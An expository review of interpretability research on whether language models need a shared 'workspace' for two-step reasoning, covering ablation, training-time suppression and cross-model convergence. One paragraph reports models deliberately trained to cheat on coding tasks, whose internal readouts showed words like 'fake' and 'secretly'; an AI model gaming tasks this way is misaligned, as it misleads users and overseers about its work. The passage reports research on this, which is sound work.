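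*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) compares a model's layers before and after it generalised. While the model was still memorising, the answer to a two-step question became likely even though the intermediate fact had not clearly formed. Once the model generalised, the intermediate fact appeared first, and the answer started becoming more likely in the next layer. A model can therefore answer the same question in one step early in training and in two steps later. These results come from the logit lens, which may miss an intermediate fact stored in an unfamiliar form, but they fit the idea that a model needs an intermediate step only for new combinations of facts.

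This makes it important to know whether a test question is new to the model. A model might complete "the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands" simply because "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" often occur together. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) checks for this in OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. It identifies questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in any training passage, then tracks the model's answers across checkpoints. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to answer at least one such question after learning the two separate facts, but there were too few successes to analyse statistically.

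Two-step reasoning remains hard to study even in larger training runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions that ask for a year and require identifying an unnamed person first. Without written reasoning, the ability was only beginning to develop in the largest runs, which trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens of text. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of those models' advantage over guessing. Experiments on small artificial datasets may therefore mislead researchers about how soon two-step reasoning develops in ordinary language models.

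### The workspace before assistant training

Anthropic found the J-space in a base model, so it must form while the model is still learning to predict text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* leaves open how early in that training the J-space forms, whether gradually or abruptly, and how it changes with model size.

Later training does change what the J-space contains. In one test, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that their pain is gone. While the finished model was still reading the message, its J-lens readout included "unsafe" and "dangerous". The base model's readout at the same point included words such as "pain" and "feels", and was the same when the dose was safe.

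The researchers also compared four versions of a model that colleagues had deliberately led to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" almost never appeared in the readout of the untouched version. They were common once the model had trained on documents describing such cheating, before it had practised any. Practice made them more common, and safety training then reduced them without removing them. The contents of the J-space can therefore change before the corresponding behaviour has been trained. All four versions already had a J-space, so the comparison does not show when it formed.

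### A survey of small models

In July 2026 an independent researcher looked for a workspace in five open models with between 124 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Two were versions of GPT-2, released in 2019, and three were Qwen3 models from 2025, including one base model. The researcher fitted a J-lens to each model using 100 Wikipedia passages, then asked 90 two-step questions. For each question a model answered correctly, the researcher swapped the intermediate fact for another and checked whether the answer changed to match.

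| Model | Parameters | Correct answers | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 7 of 90 | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 15 of 90 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 8 of 90 | 3 of 8 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 28 of 90 | 11 of 28 |
| Qwen3 base | 1.7 billion | 37 of 90 | 18 of 37 |

A second measure, how concentrated the models' activity was along the J-lens's main directions, was at chance level in GPT-2 and about twice chance in Qwen3. The researcher concluded that a workspace depends on modern pretraining (the training that produces a base model), not on parameter count or instruction tuning (which teaches a model to follow requests).

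The base model's result supports the part about instruction tuning and agrees with Anthropic's result. The survey does not establish the part about parameter count, because every Qwen3 model in it is larger than both GPT-2 models. A threshold anywhere between 355 and 600 million parameters would explain the results equally well. The survey shows that a model can pass the swap test without tens of billions of parameters. Even if size is irrelevant, "modern pretraining" covers differences in data, architecture and vocabulary, and a comparison of two model families cannot separate their effects, as the researcher acknowledges.

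GPT-2 medium answered nearly twice as many questions correctly as the smallest Qwen3, yet none of its swaps worked, while three of Qwen3's did. This may be an ability without the mechanism, which would be decisive, but there are other explanations. The two models answered different questions correctly, and the survey did not rule out shortcuts like the Eiffel Tower one. The numbers are also small. If swaps were equally likely to work in both models, all three successes would still occur in Qwen3 about 3% of the time.

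The J-lens may also work badly on GPT-2, where a separate test found it less accurate than the logit lens. The intermediate fact was readable in 13 of GPT-2's 22 correct answers, but a direction that works for reading may not work for a swap. Repeating the swaps with directions found by another method would help settle this. Finally, no model in the survey produced more than one valid report of a concept that had been readable beforehand. Even the Qwen3 models therefore showed only part of what Anthropic means by a workspace, and lacked the reportability on which the J-lens is based.

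### Following the workspace through training

Two projects have taken workspace-related measurements at many training checkpoints. In one, Rahbar applied the ignition index, which measures how steeply information becomes readable from one layer to the next, to 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Rahbar had predicted a jump when induction heads form. In the 410-million-parameter model, the index rose from about 40 to 66 at step 256, well before induction heads form. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it reached 291 early on, fell to almost zero by step 4,000 and stayed low. Rahbar attributes the early extremes to curve-fitting problems. The index does not measure entry into a workspace, so neither result shows when a workspace forms.

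*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a public dataset, records how the J-lens at one layer transforms 32 fixed random directions at 24 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model. On a simple similarity measure where 1 means identical, an untrained network scored 0.51 against the finished one. It scored this high because the residual stream carries everything forward, so part of any J-lens reflects the network's architecture rather than what it has learned. With that part subtracted, the untrained network scored 0.008, and later checkpoints grew steadily more similar to the finished model.

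Steady change in the lens does not show that a workspace forms gradually, because the project did not test whether the model used the directions for anything. An abrupt change would also be ambiguous. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues) found that the overall geometry of representations passes through three distinct phases in OLMo and Pythia models, so many measurements might shift together for reasons unrelated to a workspace.

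To find out when the workspace appears, researchers would need to run swap tests at each checkpoint and also ask the model two-step questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in training. If some checkpoint answered these questions reliably, and swapping or ablating the contents of its J-space did not change its answers, then two-step reasoning would not require a J-space. If researchers found no such checkpoint, the J-space and two-step reasoning might still have developed together only because both need a lot of training.

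## Blocking or forcing a mechanism: the most direct test of necessity

If a J-space and two-step reasoning always develop together, checkpoints cannot show whether one depends on the other. Researchers can find out by preventing the J-space from forming during training, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether two-step reasoning still develops. Each test takes far more compute than ablating a finished network because it requires training a new one, but ablation can wrongly suggest that a mechanism is necessary or that it is unnecessary.

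### How ablation misleads

Ablation can make a mechanism look essential when it isn't. If a company's email stopped working overnight, most of its work would stop too, yet companies managed without email for a long time. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that ablation removes a neuron from a network "whose training process assumed the presence of that neuron". For example, some of He and Wu's small models came to depend on a workspace, although they could have learned to answer without it.

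Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant, because networks partly compensate for what they lose. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this self-repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next word, and how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output from another prompt. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct effect. Without compensation, it should be at least as large, because later layers also lose whatever they would have built on that output.

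Later layers compensated in two ways. In one example, disabling attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than usual. Late MLPs, which often hold down the score of the leading word, also held it down less. When a middle layer was disabled, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that directly added 10 points would lower the score by only about 3. The model had not been trained with methods that randomly switch off parts of a network, which could teach it to cope with such losses.

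Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair on ordinary text too, even when they removed a single attention head. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the right word scored higher without the head. Possibly 30% of the repair came from rescaling. Before a transformer scores the next word, it divides the final stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a score of 15, and removing it scales up the rest by 2%. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02, or about 14.8, so rescaling reverses more than half of the drop even though no other component has compensated for the missing head.

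Some compensation may also come from the way layers normally interact. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, layers tend to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. This happens on nearly every token, without any ablation, and the cancellation grows with the previous layer's output. If one layer writes 10 units and the next cancels 2, deleting the first layer reduces their combined output by only 8, because the second layer no longer has anything to cancel. This finding is not a measurement of self-repair, so it doesn't show how much of that effect the cancellation explains.

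Duplicate parts also make deletion tests harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues trained a small transformer with eight heads in its second layer, all of which behaved to some extent as induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. Deleting any one of the seven weaker heads made almost no difference. Accuracy was around 98% both when the strongest head was deleted and when it was the only one kept. Anyone who tested the heads one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered much.

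Deleting several heads at once does not fully solve the problem, because the effects do not simply add up. Olsson and colleagues found that deleting most of the other heads in a small model seemed to improve in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much the model's predictions improved as a passage went on, and the deletions made its ordinary predictions worse, which left more room for improvement.

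### A structure that forms reliably and is not needed

Leavitt and Morcos avoided these problems by intervening during training. They studied class-selective neurons, which respond much more strongly to one class of image, such as dogs, than to others. Image classifiers reliably develop these neurons, and researchers have often used them to explain how the networks work. But ablation studies had given conflicting results about whether the neurons mattered.

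They measured a neuron's selectivity by comparing m, its average activity for its favourite class, with r, its average activity for all the others:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

A neuron that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. One that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds only to dogs scores 1. Leavitt and Morcos then made selectivity costly during training:

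loss = classification loss + penalty strength × average selectivity

They left out the output layer, which has to be selective because each of its units stands for a class. They trained 20 copies of each network at each penalty strength. The table shows the results for three standard designs.

| Network | Reduction in average selectivity | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.6-fold (0.35 to 0.22) | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
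| ResNet18 | 3-fold (0.35 to 0.12) | No significant change |
| ResNet20 | About 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet20 | About 20-fold | Fell by about 2% |
| VGG16 | 5-fold | Fell by 0.5% |
| VGG16 | 10-fold | Fell by about 1% |

ResNet18's accuracy declined once selectivity fell below about 0.10, so a little selectivity may help. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy much more than penalising it did. Even the smallest reward tested lowered ResNet18's accuracy, and the largest reduced it to about 25%.

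A network might satisfy such a penalty by spreading the structure across several neurons instead of removing it. Suppose neuron A responds only to dogs and neuron B only to cats. The network could replace them with neurons that compute A + B and A − B. Neither responds only to dogs, but their sum, 2A, does. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the combination of neurons with the highest selectivity, and found that this maximum also fell as the penalty grew. They also compared whole layers using a measure that ignores this kind of mixing. Penalised networks differed more from ordinary networks than from one another, which would not happen if they had only rearranged the same information.

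In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, so selectivity may have survived there in a hidden form. The experiments also cover only image classification. Within those limits, class selectivity is the clearest case of a structure that forms reliably in independently trained networks even though they can perform about as well with far less of it.

### Suppressing induction heads

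Testing induction heads is more important, because researchers have credited them with a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* compares them with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task, in 12 fully trained models. Some heads do both jobs, so the study deletes induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this harmed learning from examples about as little as deleting random heads did. Deleting function-vector heads while sparing induction heads did serious harm, and the difference widened with model size. In the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, the two kinds mattered about equally.

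These ablations leave open whether a model needs induction heads earlier in training, since many function-vector heads begin as induction heads. Singh and colleagues had already trained their small transformer with only one second-layer head active from the start. The network learned the task whichever head they chose, but more slowly. This shows that it didn't need the extra heads, but not that it could learn without an induction head, since the remaining head could still become one.

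Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, went further and removed most of the incentive to form induction heads. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one, they excluded from the loss every token the model could predict by copying from earlier in the passage, about 32% of the total. If "Ada Quill" appears twice, for example, the second "Quill" doesn't count toward the loss.

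By the end of training, this model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 attention heads ever became a strong pattern matcher, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. The drop in the number of tokens that counted toward the training loss does not fully explain the difference. Şahin and colleagues trained a third model for 5,000 steps, leaving out the same number of tokens at random. At 5,000 steps, it continued 93.5% of the sequences correctly, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model with suppressed copying.

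The suppressed model could still learn from examples. Şahin and colleagues tested it on 34 tasks that call for new answers, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". It averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some of the ordinary model's success came from repeating an answer that was among the examples. When the researchers chose examples that did not contain the answer, the suppressed model outscored the ordinary one, 22.1% to 15.1%. On this version of the test, both models acquired the ability at similar points in training.

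Function-vector heads also developed in the suppressed model, and its performance depended on them. They can therefore form without the usual set of strong induction heads, and without the sudden change in which those heads normally form. The suppression was incomplete, so function-vector heads might still depend on a few weak induction heads. Some of the remaining pattern matching may come from the random starting weights, which would make it hard to eliminate.

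A stricter version also left out tokens that merely resembled earlier ones, and cut copying by 89%. On the standard test, the model trained this way did significantly better than the ordinary one on 7 tasks and worse on 17. With answers excluded from the examples, it did better on 16 and worse on 10. This version left out more than half of all tokens, so some of its worse results may be due to having less to learn from. The main comparison involved only one model of each kind, but two further runs and a pair of larger models gave similar results.

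Suppressing a mechanism can impair the related ability. Şahin and colleagues cite *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) as evidence that language models trained to fill in missing words must develop attention patterns that follow sentence structure before they can acquire grammatical abilities. They also describe work by Wang and Murfet (2026), who accelerated, delayed or prevented the formation of induction heads in a 3-million-parameter model by giving some training tokens more weight than others. Complete suppression may therefore be possible, at least in small models.

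### Encouraging a mechanism

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, did the reverse and added snippets of training text designed to produce induction heads. Each snippet consisted of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. Early in training, about half of the ordinary passages came with a snippet, and this share fell steadily to zero. They compared models trained with and without snippets at three sizes, the largest with a billion parameters, and gave both groups the same amount of computation.

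At the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers, but scores on standard tests barely changed. At a billion parameters, the model trained only on ordinary text did clearly better on simple tasks taught by example. Its induction activity also peaked earlier and higher, which fits poorly with Sabry and Belz's conclusion that the snippets reliably increased such activity. At every size, models trained only on ordinary text predicted such text better, perhaps partly because the snippets had replaced some of it in the other models' training data.

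Deleting the strongest induction heads lowered scores on the simple tasks by 19.5% in the ordinary billion-parameter model, but by only 14.5% in the model trained with repeated snippets. Deleting random heads lowered them by 4.0% and 2.6%, respectively. Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets led the model to form duplicate heads, so it depended less on any one of them. Some of the damage in both models may come from deleting heads that also carry function vectors, since this ablation did not spare those heads.

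Encouraging a mechanism can show whether its absence was limiting an ability, but not whether the ability requires it, because every model in the comparison can still develop the mechanism.

### An experiment for the workspace

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that multi-hop reasoning almost disappears when researchers ablate the J-space of a trained model. A suppression experiment would prevent the J-space from forming during training, to test whether a model can learn multi-hop reasoning without it.

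The simplest penalty would target the part of the residual stream that a few J-lens directions can explain:

loss = prediction loss + λ × (share explained by J-lens directions − share explained by random directions)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty. If the best 25 J-lens directions explain 10% of the stream's variance and the best 25 from an equally large random set explain 3%, the penalty is 0.07λ. Without the subtraction, the penalty would also count chance overlap. The J-lens changes as the network learns, so researchers would have to recompute it regularly, though a small sample of text would be enough. The penalty should not apply to the last layers or to the word the model is about to produce, for the same reason that Leavitt and Morcos excluded the output layer.

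This version penalises only representations that resemble words, so it would not penalise a workspace that used another format. A second version could penalise sharing, by raising the loss when many components read from the same directions. The components that look up capitals and currencies would then each need their own copy of "Germany".

The hardest part would be making sure that the model had not formed a workspace that the J-lens missed. Researchers could find a direction for Germany without the J-lens by averaging the model's activity over many prompts about Germany and subtracting the average for other countries. They could then replace it with the direction for Japan. If the model's answers about the capital, currency and language all changed to match, it would still have a shared representation, even if the J-lens did not show one. Non-linear probes could also help, since the first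 linear probes failed to find the board in Othello-GPT.

Ablation would be a poor final check because it is less sensitive than transplants and can miss a workspace that has a backup route, as it did in He and Wu's models.

The main test should use two-step questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in the training text, and the model should answer without writing out its steps. Researchers should also test each fact separately, along with grammar and ordinary prediction, and state in advance which abilities they expect to fail. It would also help to test the model with written steps allowed. If it can combine the facts in writing but not silently, the penalty has not simply stopped it from learning them.

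The experiment would need at least three comparison networks. One would train without a penalty, and another with an equally strong penalty on random directions, to measure general damage. A third would have the J-space penalty for only half of its training. If two-step reasoning and a J-space both appeared soon after the penalty ended, that would strengthen the case for a connection between them. Researchers would need to repeat each run from several random starts and at several penalty strengths, and to train the penalised networks for longer, in case the penalty only delayed the ability.

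The table shows how the main outcomes would affect the claim that multi-hop reasoning requires a workspace.

| Outcome in the penalised network | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| Two-step reasoning develops normally, and no shared representation is found | Down: the J-space is used in ordinary models but not required |
| It develops, but needs more training | Down: the J-space is not required, though its efficiency could explain why training produces it |
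| It develops together with a shared representation that does not resemble words | Down for the J-space, but a workspace in some other format could still be required |
| It never develops, while other abilities and the network with the random penalty are normal | Up, towards required under constraints, for this architecture, size and training |
| Most abilities suffer, or the random penalty does as much damage | No change: the penalty is too crude |
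| The J-space forms despite the penalty | No change: the suppression has failed |

A single network with the first outcome would refute the claim for networks of its kind, provided the search for a hidden workspace was thorough. The fourth outcome would be less conclusive, because the penalty might also have blocked some other way of solving the problem. The claim would become convincing only if the ability failed to develop under several different penalties, and even then it would not apply to every possible system.

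Cost is a serious obstacle, because the network must be large enough to learn two-step reasoning. Even the best model in the survey of small open models, with 1.7 billion parameters, correctly answered fewer than half of the two-step questions. The full design would require dozens of training runs at about that size or larger.

None of these suppression studies targeted a workspace. Anthropic's reflection training changed the contents of an existing J-space, and Nanda's replication used an ordinarily trained model. The closest result is from He and Wu, whose small models with direct links between modules learned to combine two facts without a shared workspace. But He and Wu divided the facts between modules and supplied the links themselves, so their result doesn't show whether a transformer would find such an arrangement on its own.

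## Comparing independently trained networks, and networks with brains

Comparing existing systems takes much less work than preventing a workspace from forming, which would require dozens of training runs. Similarities between independent systems are evidence of convergence because they are unlikely to be coincidental, as with the wings that evolved separately in four lineages. This argument fails if the systems are not independent. Sparrows and robins, for example, inherited their wings from a common ancestor, so together they count as only one case of wings evolving.

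### Ten models that count as little more than one

Statisticians have a formula for how much a set of related observations is worth. If every pair among n observations has a correlation of r, their average is as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Suppose researchers test ten language models for a workspace, and the results correlate at 0.8, a figure chosen only for illustration. Together, the ten models provide as much evidence as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent models. Testing a hundred such models would barely help, because the equivalent number of independent models can never exceed 1/0.8 = 1.25. With a correlation of 0.2, ten models would provide as much evidence as about 3.6 independent ones.

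Language models have at least four shared causes that could make their results agree:

- Text: developers train on overlapping collections of text from the web.
- Design: nearly all of the models are transformers, so they all have a residual stream.
- Training recipe: developers use the same next-token loss and similar ways of turning a base model into an assistant.
- Measuring tool: a method that favours a certain pattern will tend to find it in every model.

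The design of networks can strongly influence how similar they appear. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models from eight families using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether two models treat the same inputs as similar and gives 1 for a perfect match. Trained models scored 0.612 with one another, but untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864. Since random networks have learned nothing, a high score by itself isn't evidence that training made two models similar.

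The measuring tool can also affect how similar networks appear. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* compares 23 language models from five families by which words have similar J-lens directions in each model. The average similarity between families, measured by CKA, was 0.78 in late layers. When the researchers replaced the learned layers of ten models with random ones, keeping only the table that converts the final stream into word scores, the similarity was still 0.57. The J-lens always includes that table, so much of the similarity would appear regardless of what the layers had learned.

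### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for convergence. It proposes that networks trained on different data, for different goals, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, pictures and sentences are like the shadows, because the same world produces both.

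The main measure of similarity compares nearest neighbours across 1,024 captioned pictures. Each picture has a list of the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly, and each caption has a list of the ten others that a language model represents most similarly. If a picture's list and its caption's list have three items in common, that pair scores 0.3. The final score is the average over all 1,024 pairs, and unrelated models would get about 0.01.

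Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also represented images more similarly. Better language models also had representations more similar to those of vision models, although neither was necessarily trained on the other's data. But the highest score between language and vision was 0.16, which means that, on average, fewer than two out of ten nearest neighbours were shared. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences left to explain.

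They suggest three causes. A model that must do many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from. A larger model is more likely to find the best one, if there is a best one. And deep networks tend towards simple solutions, which limits the number of ways they can differ. For one kind of training, Huh and colleagues also offer a proof. It concerns networks that learn to represent two things as similar according to how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

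similarity(a, b) = log [ P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ] + a constant

If lemons and limes appear together eight times as often as chance, their similarity is log 8 plus the constant. When pictures and descriptions correspond one to one, these frequencies are the same in both media, so both networks must learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what a picture contains, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not strictly cover such captions.

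Later tests of the hypothesis have had mixed results. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) supports it, reporting that vision and language models share distinctions of meaning that match human judgments. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two reasons similarity scores can be too high. Some measures, including CKA, give higher scores when models represent each item with more numbers, even if the models have nothing in common. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to score high by luck.

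Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeating the whole analysis many times. Only agreement beyond what the shuffled data could produce then counted:

corrected score = (score − shuffled threshold) / (1 − shuffled threshold)

With a threshold of 0.30, the correction reduces a raw score of 0.40 to 0.14. After correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

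Even that may overstate the similarity. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that among only 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a car may be almost any other vehicle. With millions of items, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. In their main comparison, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the same kind of test, so the size of the collection alone does not explain the drop. Recent language models also did not continue the upward trend when Koepke and colleagues ranked them by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

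The evidence therefore suggests that vision and language models represent broad categories similarly, and that models given the same kind of input are much more alike. But two models can represent the same things as similar and still process them differently. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict whether the answer would be correct. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models partly shared the information that the probes used, but removing it changed at most 5.5% of answers, so the models mostly did not use it.

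Usama and Chang found one suggestive exception: in school mathematics, models were more alike on problems that most of them got right, whereas in science, common sense and questions about popular misconceptions, they were more alike on problems that most got wrong. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to use similar ones. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, but it agrees with the first of Huh and colleagues' causes, and it implies that convergence on a mechanism should depend on the task.

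### Grid cells

Research on grid cells gives a reason for caution about apparent convergence between networks and brains. As a rat explores a room, each grid cell in its brain fires at a set of points that form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. These cells help the rat with path integration, or tracking its position by adding up its own movements. DeepMind (2018) trained a network to locate itself in a virtual environment, mainly from its velocity, and found grid-like patterns inside the network. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues) reported hexagonal grids in networks whose units could not have negative activity. These results seemed to show that learning to navigate led networks to the brain's solution.

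*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested whether networks trained to track their position develop grid cells, using more than 11,000 networks that varied in design, training procedure and output. Most learned to estimate their position in a virtual room 2.2 metres square to within 10 centimetres. Few developed anything like grid cells, even though one grid-like unit was enough to count and the search concentrated on settings that had produced grids before.

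Whether grids formed depended on the output the networks were trained to produce. Networks that had to give their position as coordinates did not form grids. Other networks had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each of which responds to one location. Grids did not form when that activity was a simple bump around the location. They formed when the bump had a ring of negative activity around it, which real place cells lack, and only for particular versions of that shape. Such a shape favours patterns that repeat at one spacing, and units whose activity can't be negative tend to arrange those patterns in hexagons. The width the programmers chose for the bump set the spacing of the grid.

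Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that this was unsurprising because their theory had already specified the conditions for hexagonal grids, and grids appeared robustly when those conditions held and not otherwise. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, renewed the challenge, arguing that researchers had in effect inserted the grids separately. The 2022 reply is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it does not support the idea that path integration requires grid cells. Thousands of networks do the task without them, and both sides accept that some conditions produce none.

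Grid cells may still be the best solution to a narrower problem. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews two decades of theory and concludes that three demands together explain most of the pattern: path integration, a very precise code for position, and biological limits, such as firing rates that must be low and can't be negative. A grid cell fires in many places, so one cell can't identify a location, but several grids with different spacings can, much as remainders after division by 7 and by 13 identify a number. The regular pattern also makes updating easy, because a step north always moves activity from a given cell to the same next cell, wherever the animal is. Models that combine all three demands form several grids with different spacings, as the brain does, whereas the networks that Schaeffer and colleagues trained formed only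 one.

The researchers knew what the brain's code looked like and could keep adjusting their networks until grids appeared, so anyone who counted only the published networks with grids would have seen impressive convergence. Researchers who know workspace theory face the same temptation when they look for J-spaces. A survey that also counts models that reason well without a J-space is therefore more informative than reports of J-spaces in successful models.

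### A synergistic core

A comparison that does not depend on the J-lens comes from Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They measured synergy, which is information that two sources provide only in combination. If you toss two coins, neither coin alone tells you whether they match, but together they do. Redundancy is the opposite case, in which each source already provides the same information, like two thermometers in one room. The information that two sources give about a target divides into four parts:

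total = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic

In the coin example, the first three are zero and the last is 1 bit.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues had language models write 100-token responses to prompts ranging from grammar correction to imaginative writing. At each token, they recorded the size of every attention head's output. For each pair of heads, they calculated how much synergistic and redundant information persisted from one token to the next, and they ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant. In Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while heads in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. They found the same pattern in a DeepSeek model when they measured its experts (alternative feed-forward blocks) instead of its heads.

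Andrea Luppi and colleagues had found a similar arrangement in the human brain. Redundancy dominates in sensory and motor areas, and synergy in regions associated with complex thought and the global workspace. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) adds that redundancy is much the same across primates, but synergy is greater in humans. In the language model Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually, so the transformer design alone does not produce it.

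The synergistic parts also affect behaviour. Switching off the most synergistic heads or experts first changed four models' outputs more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter lowered scores on mathematics problems more than adding it to a random quarter, and adding noise to the redundant parts lowered them least. The researchers also trained only half of a small model's heads at a time. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half improved mathematical performance more than training the redundant half. With ordinary training on worked examples, the choice of half made no significant difference.

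Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the pattern reflects a computational necessity, and *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* describes the core as causally necessary for abilities that involve integration. The ablations show only that these models use the core. Even that conclusion calls for caution, because redundant parts have backups by definition, so removing them should do little harm. Synergistic heads are also concentrated in the middle layers, while the random ablations drew on the whole model. A better control would remove heads that are less synergistic but in the same layers. The measure also records only how much a head writes, not what it writes, so it can't show that information reaches many parts of the model through a common channel.

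The likeness to the brain may arise simply because any system that turns input into output has parts between the two where information from different sources can combine. Training might produce a synergistic middle in almost any such system, with or without a workspace. Also, although the models come from five developers, all are transformers trained on human text.

### Workspaces in humans and crows

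The human side of the comparison is uncertain too. In 2025, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues in the Cogitate Consortium published an adversarial test in which people looked at clearly visible pictures for different lengths of time. The researchers recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in some patients, electrodes inside the skull. Some results fit workspace theory, since parts of the frontal cortex carried information about what people saw and their activity synchronised with that of early visual areas. But the prefrontal cortex lacked the predicted ignition when a picture disappeared, and it carried little information about some features that people consciously saw.

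These results count against a specific account of when and where the brain's workspace acts. They are weaker evidence against a shared channel for reasoning, because the experiment tested how people perceive pictures and did not require them to reason through several steps.

Birds provide a more independent comparison than a second mammal would. Their last common ancestor with mammals lived more than 300 million years ago, and their forebrains lack the six-layered cortex that supports complex thought in people. Crows nevertheless make tools, plan and solve new problems. In 2020 Andreas Nieder and colleagues trained two crows to report whether they had seen a faint flash. The birds did not find out which response to make until after a delay, so activity during the delay could not simply be preparation for a particular movement. In a forebrain area that plays a role similar to the prefrontal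 cortex, early activity mostly followed the brightness of the flash, while later activity predicted what the crow would report, even for flashes so faint that it sometimes missed them.

That late signal resembles the entry of a stimulus into a workspace, but recordings from one area cannot show that the information was broadcast to others. It is clearer that complex cognition does not require a layered cortex, because crows are capable of it without one. If crows do have a workspace, then workspaces have evolved at least twice, with different arrangements of cells but from the same basic parts of the forebrain, which birds and mammals both inherited.

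### The inheritance objection

Language models learn from what people write, so they are more closely connected to the human brain than crows are. If people have a workspace, it has probably left traces in their text. A written argument takes up one point at a time, carries results forward and reports what the writer was thinking. A model that predicts such text might do best by keeping a small set of reportable ideas active, as the writer did. In that case, the J-space would show that training can copy a human way of thinking, but not that intelligence leads to it. Huh and colleagues raise a related concern about their own hypothesis, which is that researchers often want AI to reason as people do, and so may select systems that converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

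The objection is serious, but imitating behaviour does not guarantee copying the process behind it. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary paths predicted them accurately without learning the force that produces them. Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token, not for resembling the writer's brain. If a workspace was the easiest way to predict text, why it was useful still needs explaining. Human text might instead have made a workspace useful for prediction when it would not be useful for other kinds of problem.

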